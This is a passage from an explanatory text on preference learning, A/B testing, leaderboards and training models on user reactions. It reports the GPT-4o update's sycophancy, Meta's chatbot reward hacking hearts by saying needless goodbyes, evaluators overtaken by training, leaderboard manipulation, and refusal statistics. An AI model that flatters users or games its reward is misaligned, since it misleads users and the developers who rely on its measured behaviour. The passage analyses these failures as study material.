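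Models can also lose diversity before preference training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) examines the Olmo 3 models, whose developers published versions from each stage of training. Models that learned to reason from a narrow set of worked examples lost more diversity while imitating those examples. Models trained to follow instructions lost more in the later stage, when they learned from preferences. A developer who adjusts only β may therefore miss the stage where a model loses more diversity.

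Training does not always make models too uniform. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models are more varied than they should be on a given dataset, and fine-tuning on suitable examples can correct either too much or too little variety.

### Groups hidden in pooled votes

The 60/40 calculation assumed that the reward model had captured the split correctly. With three or more candidates, pooled votes can produce a ranking that surprises the majority. Suppose 100 students rank three explanations of recursion:

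| Students | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Code | Definition | Joke |
| 40 | Definition | Joke | Code |

Code gets 60% of the votes against each of the others, so it averages 60%. The definition gets 40% against code and 100% against the joke, so it averages 70%. The joke averages 20%. A reward model trained equally on all three pairs will score the definition highest, although most students prefer code. If the developer removes the joke, which was nobody's first choice, code wins by 60 to 40.

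Voting theorists call this averaging rule the Borda count. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the standard training method ranks responses by Borda count when the data contain hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Here, the hidden context is each student's group.

The rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60 students who like code falsely rank the definition last, its average falls to 40% and code wins.

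A more serious weakness is that a vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of the votes, so training on those votes teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

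Collecting more votes of the same kind can't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong preferences, since the people with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about the response. They tested the idea on a mix of annotators' judgments, some of helpfulness and some of harmlessness, without giving the reward model the criterion used for each. The ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety rules. One version of the new model, which used a score near the bottom of each range, did so for 13%, but it was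 two points less accurate in judging helpfulness.

A cautious score makes sense for dangerous requests. For matters of taste, it might favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

If the developer knows which group each user belongs to, training can account for it. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a method that compares each reward with the usual rewards for people with similar preferences, so that the largest group doesn't set the standard for everyone. The method outperformed the ordinary one in controlled tests. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that preference data often lack the annotator's identity or type, so the developer may have to infer the groups from behaviour.

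### Offering more than one answer

Matching the spread of preferences seems fair, but it has a cost when each user gets only one answer. Suppose 60% of users want style A, 40% want style B, and the system can't tell them apart. A model that uses A 60% of the time will satisfy 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of users, while one that always uses A will satisfy 60%. The results are different if users see two answers and need to like only one:

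| How the system answers | Satisfied with one answer | Satisfied with at least one of two |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 60% | 60% |
| A 98.3% of the time (β = 0.1) | 60% | 61% |
| A 60% of the time | 52% | 76% |
| One answer in each style | – | 100% |

Random variety helps when people can ask for another answer, but deliberately offering contrasting answers works much better. The varied candidate sets in Community Alignment have the same advantage. But offering several answers gives users more to read, which is reasonable when they are choosing a poem and annoying when they have asked a factual question.

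Developers can ask for variety in the prompt with almost no extra effort. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on 12 topics. One of them, which told the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés, nearly tripled a measure of how widely the responses' embeddings spread. Among responses that the labelling model could classify, the most effective rewordings reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. However, the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the share of responses that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not check whether the new metaphors were good.

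Prompting may not restore all the variety that training removed. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares stories by models trained to follow instructions with stories by base models from the same families, which have not had that training. The trained models' stories were considerably less varied, even when the prompt asked for several different stories or told the model to brainstorm first.

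Some changes to training could help. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes earlier methods that treat similarly popular answers as ties, so the model doesn't have to learn that one is better. In the 60/40 example, a tie would set the reward gap to zero, and a 50/50 split would then stay unchanged even with a small β. The developer would still have to decide how close a vote must be to count as a tie.

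Deliberate exploration, as in a bandit algorithm, can reveal demand that past ratings missed. Suppose an assistant that always uses style A tries style B on 500 people. About 200 of them will be satisfied, whereas about 300 would have been satisfied with A, so the developer gives up about 100 satisfied users to learn how popular B is. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which differences between users can make deliberate exploration unnecessary, because serving each person's apparent favourite already provides enough information about the alternatives. The result doesn't apply to answers that the system never considers for anyone.

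A 40% approval rate for style B, like a Bradley–Terry score, doesn't show whether 40% of people always want B or everyone wants it 40% of the time. To tell the two apart, the developer has to observe the same people's reactions to both styles more than once.

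## Testing a change with live users

Watching the same people react to both styles takes time, so a company that wants to change its assistant quickly will usually run an A/B test instead. The test shows which version users prefer on average, which is often all a developer needs to choose a default. It normally comes late in the process because users will see any mistakes the earlier checks missed.

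### From offline checks to full release

Suppose a developer has retrained an assistant to explain programming concepts with code first. A careful release has five stages:

| Stage | Who sees the new version | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline checks | Nobody | Wrong answers, privacy leaks, known dangers | Anything nobody wrote a test for |
| Staff trials | Employees | An odd tone or habit that no test measures | Problems for people unlike the staff |
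| Small A/B test | A random sample of users | Changes in ratings and usage | Rare harms, slow harms, harms that users enjoy |
| Gradual rollout | A growing share of users | Crashes, rarer failures, public complaints | Effects that take weeks |
| Monitoring | Everyone | Slow effects and new kinds of use | Whatever the team isn't looking for |

Developers can make offline checks more realistic by using real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in response to messages that resembled users' own, with identifying details removed. Nobody has to read the new answers in a check like this. But the later messages in a stored conversation respond to the old model, so developers can't tell from them how the conversation would have gone with the new one.

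In OpenAI's staff trials, which the company calls "vibe checks", experts who know its written rules for model behaviour spend a lot of time chatting with each new version. They may notice behaviour that nobody has thought to measure. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, sees a limitation in these trials because many people at leading labs use cleverly written prompts or special versions of the models, so their experience can differ from the average user's.

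In a gradual rollout, the developer might give the new model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, stopping if errors or complaints increase. Each stage must last long enough for complaints to arrive. OpenAI rolled out the flattering GPT-4o update to everyone in two days, which left little time for this. Developers continue monitoring the model while it is in use. After launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI kept measuring the safety categories from its offline tests and adjusted its safeguards as needed.

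### How many users a test needs

The size of an A/B test depends on how often users react and how small a change the developer wants to detect. If a share p of messages gets the reaction, and δ is the smallest difference in that share worth detecting, each version needs roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

messages. The 16 comes from two conventional choices, a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. To satisfy both, δ has to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference, which is √(2p(1 − p)/n), and 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

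Suppose one message in 1,000 gets a heart, and the new version raises this by 9.7%, to 1.097 in 1,000. The difference is only 0.000097, so each version needs about 1.7 million messages. A 28% rise needs about 0.2 million. (Meta has reported rises of both sizes.) Reactions that are more common need far fewer:

| Share of messages that get the reaction | To detect a 9.7% rise | To detect a 28% rise |
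|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,700,000 | 204,000 |
| 1% | 168,000 | 20,000 |
| 50% | 1,700 | 200 |

With a million messages per version, the first test would detect the 9.7% rise only about 58% of the time. Continued chats are a tempting measure because a test can finish a thousand times sooner if half of all messages lead to another one (bottom row), though the result may be hard to interpret.

The formula treats every message as independent, but one user's messages are not. Someone who likes pressing hearts will press them under either version, so 20 messages from that person carry less information than one message from each of 20 people. The usual correction multiplies n by

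1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of messages per user and ρ measures how alike one user's reactions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 20 messages per user and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, and the test for a 9.7% rise needs about 3.3 million messages per version, from 166,000 people.

Assigning versions message by message would reduce this problem, but the assistant's style would keep changing in the middle of conversations. A user might also give version B's party plan a thumbs-up because version A had earlier asked about the child's age.

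When a live test compares several candidates, the winner's lead is partly luck, as it is in a prompt search. Testing the winner again with new users gives a better estimate of the gain.

### How long a test should run

Some reactions are to the change itself. When explanations suddenly start with code, students may rate them highly for a week because the style is new, and then stop noticing. Statisticians call this a novelty effect. The opposite also happens, when people dislike a new version mainly because they were used to the old one. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times. (In that case the new model really was less effusive, so habit was probably only part of the reason.)

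A developer can look for novelty effects by plotting the gap between the two versions week by week. If the gap shrinks steadily, the first week's result overstated the benefit. The developer can also compare only new users, who never used the old version, or keep a small random group on the old version for months after launch.

A short test may miss harms that take time to appear. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

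However, people can keep using a product without being satisfied with it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Loneliness may have caused some of the heavy use, but a company that treats daily visits as a sign of success would count these people among its most satisfied customers.

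### Estimating an untested version from logs

Even a small A/B test shows people something untried. Sometimes a developer can estimate the result first, from logs of the old policy.

Suppose an assistant chooses at random between concise and detailed answers, with an 80% chance of a concise one. Of 1,000 users, 800 saw a concise answer and 480 of them liked it. The other 200 saw a detailed answer and 140 of them liked it. Overall approval was 62%. The developer wants to know what the approval rate would be if the assistant gave detailed answers 80% of the time.

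The method gives each logged reaction a weight, which is the new policy's probability of showing that answer divided by the old policy's. Concise answers get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and detailed answers get 0.8/0.2 = 4. Then

estimated approval = (480 × 0.25 + 140 × 4)/1,000 = 0.68.

In general, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ [π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ,

where xᵢ is a request, aᵢ is the answer the user saw, rᵢ is the reaction, and the two πs are the policies' probabilities of giving that answer to that request. This is called inverse propensity scoring.

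The estimate is less precise than one would expect from 1,000 users because it depends mostly on the 200 who saw detailed answers. Its margin of error is about five percentage points either way, about the same as in a live test of the new policy on 320 users.

The estimate also assumes that the old policy chose answers at random. If the assistant had given detailed answers mainly to students with difficult questions, the 70% approval for those answers would be weak evidence of how students with easy questions would rate them. Weighting can correct for this only if the developer recorded the probability of each answer for each kind of request, and each kind had some chance of getting either answer.

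The method fails for answers that the old policy never gave. If the assistant never told a joke, the weight for jokes would require dividing by zero, and the log has no reactions to jokes. Showing jokes to a small random share of users would provide the missing data. A bandit algorithm that chooses at random, such as Thompson sampling, collects data like this as it runs, as long as the developer saves the probability of each choice.

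A retrained language model comes close to this failure even when its style has barely changed, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. If the new model is 1% more likely than the old one to write each word of a 500-word answer, that answer's weight is 1.01^500, or about 145, and a few logged answers can then determine the result. Reweighting therefore suits choices within a fixed candidate set or between a few styles. A developer will usually need the live test to evaluate a new model.

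### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had run offline evaluations, staff trials and an A/B test on the update it later withdrew. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily).

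Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidate versions and that the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

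The offline behaviour tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, the company had to weigh a few experts' unease against good scores and an A/B test in which users had liked HH, and it released the model.

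Complaints began immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to go back to GG, a version from late March. The rollback removed only some of the sycophancy, because GG was sycophantic too, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT annoying. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

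Users did like HH, so the A/B test seems to have measured what it was designed to measure. But each user saw only their own chats, and a compliment that is pleasant in one conversation can cause trouble over many. A single approval rate can also hide large differences between kinds of conversation. Lambert wonders whether HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed mainly at personal reflection and debate. If so, separate results for each kind of conversation might have revealed the problem.

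Lambert thinks the decision to launch reflected researchers' habits more than bad intentions. They spend their careers improving measurable scores, and here they had to weigh perhaps hundreds of good scores against a feeling. Some people suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, but Lambert's contacts who train chatbots' behaviour said they weren't thinking about keeping users hooked at all. That is hard to reconcile with the reporters' finding that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Both could be true if the people training the model were not the ones judging its success.

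A larger test would not have helped much without better measurements. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. By the formula above, an A/B test with roughly 100,000 users per version could detect a 50% rise in that share, but only if someone looked for the signs and the test lasted long enough for the distress to develop. At the time of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI was not searching conversations for psychological distress.

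### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to improve its offline and A/B tests, give staff trials more weight, announce small updates more clearly, and in some cases offer an early trial to users who volunteered to give feedback.

The clearest progress is in measuring sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a sycophancy score that the company used both to evaluate the model and as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages likely to elicit flattery, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

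These A/B tests made better use of live traffic than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI assessed a random sample of replies for sycophancy, so the result did not depend on whether users minded being flattered. However, OpenAI reported only relative percentages, not the underlying rates. If the training reward and the test define sycophancy the same way, both will miss the same kinds of sycophancy.

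In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT again with help from more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in conversations about distress. OpenAI also added tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. A Stanford team working with the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still poor at noticing harmful patterns across a long conversation. A test that scores replies one at a time could easily miss this weakness. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

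Outsiders have a harder time judging whether a bad personality would now stop a launch, since cancelled releases rarely become public. The commercial pressure remains. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that called for 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Public votes on Arena

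Developers can also collect feedback outside their own products. Arena, the anonymous voting site that started as Chatbot Arena, resembles both an offline benchmark and a live test. Real people submit real requests, but they visit to compare models, often without the stored memories or months of regular use that shape answers in a personal account. They may also vote on an answer without ever acting on it.

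Arena ranks models by their Bradley–Terry scores, rescaled to resemble chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%. Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes and its score looks stable. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error would be roughly 20 points either way.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that large companies could exploit this uncertainty. Arena let developers test unreleased versions under false names, and only released versions appeared on the leaderboard. Meta privately tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes the highest-scoring one will tend to publish one whose score was raised by luck.

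The researchers submitted the same small model twice to see how much scores vary. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing more versions steadily raised the best score, though the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

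Arena replied that the simulated numbers depended on how different the researchers had assumed the versions would be. It estimated the advantage at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

Arena's estimate is plausible if luck is the only advantage. Among 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, chance would put the highest score about 14 points above the true one. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that really differ in how much Arena's voters like them. Arena sees choosing among such versions as a benefit, because it helps companies find their best models. Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will choose the model that gets the most votes instead of the one that works best.

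The Llama 4 case partly supports the second view. Meta had submitted a version customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison was disappointed that, in the later dispute, Arena hadn't addressed the incentive to test dozens of models and publish only the best.

The two sides also argued about access to data. Companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all such prompts. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge and no human votes. This objection is fair because a benchmark can match Arena's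 ranking of ordinary models and still overrate a model trained on prompts similar to the benchmark's.

Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Arena objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the battles and gave 40.9% instead. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The total rises to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, when it includes models that anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts private.

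Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges. Arena now sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. Its annualized revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

### What Arena's rules allow now

Arena has adopted some of the critics' recommendations. This is how its rules stood in October 2026, as set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

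| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private test score | No. The company gets the results privately and can withdraw a model |
| Cap the number of private versions | Several allowed, limited only by Arena's capacity |
| Remove open and proprietary models in equal shares | No quotas |
| Show models to voters fairly | Usually equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Yes |

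If Arena tested a model before its release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. These votes reduce the effect of a lucky start, but they don't remove the incentive to submit the version that voters will like best. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the April version of the rules, listed more exposure for new or leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the October version omits this example.

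Arena also reweights its data so that showing one model more often doesn't bias the scores. But as with the logs of concise and detailed answers, reweighting can't supply missing results, such as the scores of withdrawn versions.

Voters can also distort the ranking. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested three kinds of manipulation on about 100,000 stored Arena votes covering 55 models. To promote a model, someone can vote for weak models over its rivals, ask questions in a language it handles unusually well, or enter copies of models that it beats easily but its rivals don't. Each method raised some models by 15 to 20 places, and all three together raised some by up to 45. These methods work because a Bradley–Terry ranking shares the weaknesses of the Borda count.

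The largest gains from dishonest voting took up to 10,000 added votes, but a gain of two or three places typically took fewer than 2,000. Cheats would also have to identify the anonymous models, which the researchers' method did correctly more than 80% of the time for models with public weights. These results come from a simulation on stored data. The live site has collected more than ten million comparisons, so a real attack would probably need many more votes.

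A few votes can decide which model ranks first, even when everyone votes honestly. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, if chosen for maximum effect, could change the top-ranked model. In a dataset of 50,000 votes, that is one or two votes. This mainly means that the top two models were almost tied, so a developer choosing between them could reasonably decide on price.

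Arena has also found biases in its own data. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats on the site into comparisons between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to its scoring formula.

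Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard for agents has used people's behaviour, such as whether they download the files an agent produces or ask it to try again. These signals need careful definition too. One originally measured only whether a model fixed its mistake after a user's correction, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to count every reply it could judge.

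## Training a model on user reactions

A badly defined signal gives some models the wrong rank on a leaderboard, but training on it changes how a model behaves. For instance, a model trained on Arena's original correction signal could have earned more credit by making more mistakes.

This would be reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward's designers wanted to encourage. Training on live reactions gives a model many chances to do this, because it creates a feedback loop in which user reactions change the model and the changed model draws new reactions.

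### Designing the loop

Suppose the developer of a programming assistant wants to train it on users' heart reactions. The simplest reward is 1 for a reply that gets a heart and 0 for any other. The assistant can then learn only from replies that users see, and few of those get a heart. The developer could instead train a user-signal model on past reactions to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then use its predictions to train the assistant on millions of replies that no user sees. But the assistant would also learn from the wrong predictions.

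A heart reaction doesn't show whether the code runs, so the developer would probably add a reward for passing tests and another for safety, then decide how much each should count. Adding a new reward can upset that balance. OpenAI believes a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped cause this problem in its GPT-4o update.

The developer also has to decide how often to update the model and which test results would stop a release. Frequent updates keep the data on-policy, because users react to nearly the same version that is in training, but they leave less time for checks.

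Some companies have people interpret user reactions before using them in training. Cognition says its developers use feedback from real use of its coding agent to decide how to change training. In one case, they realised that the agent had no efficient way to look up definitions in a codebase, so they built tools for this and retrained the model. Having people interpret reactions takes longer, but they can catch misleading signals before these affect the model.

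### Hearts on Meta AI

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained its Llama 3 model on hearts that users gave to messages in Meta AI, the company's general chatbot. Users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart, which the paper calls a Love Reaction. About 0.1% of messages get one.

The researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to collect, easy to interpret, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they looked at which new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for differences such as how many prompts each user had sent at the start. A share of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

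The link between hearts and users staying is weak. An 8% rise in the odds would take a user from a 50% chance of staying to about 52%, and that rise corresponds to a difference of ten percentage points in the share of messages that receive a heart, when only 0.1% of messages receive one. The largest improvement Meta later achieved was 0.028 points, which at the same rate would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Hearts also may not cause people to stay, since someone who enjoys chatbots is more likely both to press hearts and to come back.

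To turn hearts into a reward, the researchers trained a classifier called P[Love] on a million examples. Each contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label for whether the user had left a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a classifier trained at that rate could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts in the training examples to 10%. Collecting the 100,000 hearts this required takes about 100 million messages.

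As with Bradley–Terry training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to what the user did. If the classifier predicts a 10% chance of a heart, the loss is 2.30 if the user leaves one and 0.11 if not, so an unexpected heart changes the classifier far more than the expected absence of one.

As with WildReward, each user had seen only one answer, so the classifier had no pairs to learn from. Meta tested how much this matters on a public set of annotators' comparisons. It kept one answer from each pair, labelled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a reward model on the result. This model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. However, the labels still came from annotators who had compared two answers. Hearts also depend on a user's mood and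 on whether the chat is ending, and neither factor affected the labels in this experiment.

On conversations from after the training data ended, P[Love] scored a random reply with a heart higher than a random reply without one 85% of the time. It was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones. Like WildReward before its correction, it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the researchers used a separate safety reward to counteract it.

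### More hearts and more farewells

Meta trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weight on helpfulness was always 0.7 and the weight on safety 0.3. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from models trained on annotators' comparisons.

For each prompt during training, the model wrote four answers, a reward model scored them, and the algorithm made the highest-scoring one more likely, subject to a KL penalty. Training ran for about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, which produced roughly five million answers. Users would have left hearts on only about 5,000 of those, but P[Love] could score any of them.

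The researchers then randomly assigned users to the three versions:

| Measure | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in live hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

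The 28% rise is too large to be chance, but the evidence for the smaller rise is weaker. Meta calculated its margin of error, 0.7% to 18.7%, as if every message were independent. If each user sent 20 messages with a ρ of 0.05, as in the earlier example, that margin would include zero.

The paper describes the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a Bradley–Terry score mean little because only the differences between scores matter. The weight-0.3 version's gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the weight-0.1 version. Unsafe replies rose by more than a percentage point in both versions, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that safety was maintained, though the difference may be partly noise.

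The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Average reply length changed by 2% or less. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

The version with the highest weight began to end conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after every message. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often leave a heart when they finish chatting. P[Love] learned this association, which led the chatbot to say goodbye more often.

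These farewells can explain only a small part of the 28% rise in hearts. The share of replies containing one rose by about two percentage points. Even if each added farewell doubled its reply's chance of a heart, as farewells had in the training data, total hearts would have risen by only about 2%. Most of the rise probably came from the warmer tone.

How the rewards were combined may have made the problem worse. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently did not score replies to the chat prompts used for P[Love]. A needless goodbye could raise a reply's reward on those prompts without any penalty for being unhelpful. The researchers suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the reply also has a high helpfulness score, but they did not test this. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, used their user-signal models only to select training examples and said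 that how to use them effectively in reinforcement learning was an open question.

### Turning live hearts into an offline test

Developers can also use P[Love] to evaluate new models. A new model answers 10,000 stored prompts, P[Love] scores the answers, and the developer compares the average score with the current model's. This test needs no live users, although the hearts used to train P[Love] came from online feedback. Across ten earlier models, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in A/B tests. The researchers therefore recommend using it to block releases that would lower users' satisfaction, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

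Ten models are a small sample, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. More importantly, Meta had not trained any of the ten directly on hearts. They differed for other reasons, and P[Love] was used only to predict which ones users would like. A model trained to raise its P[Love] score will also learn to produce replies that P[Love] overrates.

In Meta's own test, this did not yet spoil the predictions. The average P[Love] scores of the two versions trained on hearts were 18% and 33% above the baseline's, compared with live rises of 9.7% and 28%. The order was right, and both differences were within the live test's margins of error. (The comparison is rough, because raising the share of hearts in the training data also inflated the scores.)

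A fixed evaluator can become useless as the model it scores continues to train. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured this in a setting without users. A learned predictor scored groups of four proposals written by a language model, and the researchers then carried out the proposals to see how well they worked. Early in training, 18% of the proposals that the predictor's scores reinforced were worse than their group's average. The figure later rose to 46% and ended at 55%, about as bad as choosing at random. When the researchers kept updating the predictor, the figure stayed between 30% and 36%. The test covered only 60 starting points, but the fixed predictor's decline is too large to dismiss.

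P[Love] should also become less reliable when other conditions change. If a new model starts answering with diagrams, past hearts on text provide little basis for scoring them. Users might tire of a cheerful tone, or a redesigned app might make the heart easier to press. According to the paper, slow outcomes such as retention are much harder to predict from individual replies.

Accurately predicting heart reactions can still lead to a bad decision. Of the three versions, the one that kept saying goodbye had the highest P[Love] score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have released it.

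### Accepted suggestions in Cursor Tab

Programmers give their tools far more feedback than chatbot users give through heart reactions. Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. The experiments described here began before either change.

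Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. They wanted fewer distracting suggestions, so the model had to learn when to show nothing.

A simplified version of their reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

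0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of −0.15, so the model does better to stay silent in the second case. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size. Without such an adjustment, a model could collect easy rewards by suggesting closing brackets.

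Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. It estimates how to change the model's parameters from the average of

reward × ∇ log π(suggestion | code),

where π is the probability that the model gives the suggestion and ∇ marks the direction in which to change the parameters to make it more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the model in that direction, and a rejected one moves it in the opposite direction. The simple form of this estimate is valid only if the suggestions came from the model that is being updated. Once the model changes, Cursor needs new reactions to the new version, and releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

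GitHub Copilot, a rival coding assistant, had addressed the same problem with a filter. According to an analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite, a small separate model calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed no suggestion. Cursor's method builds this decision into the model that writes the suggestions.

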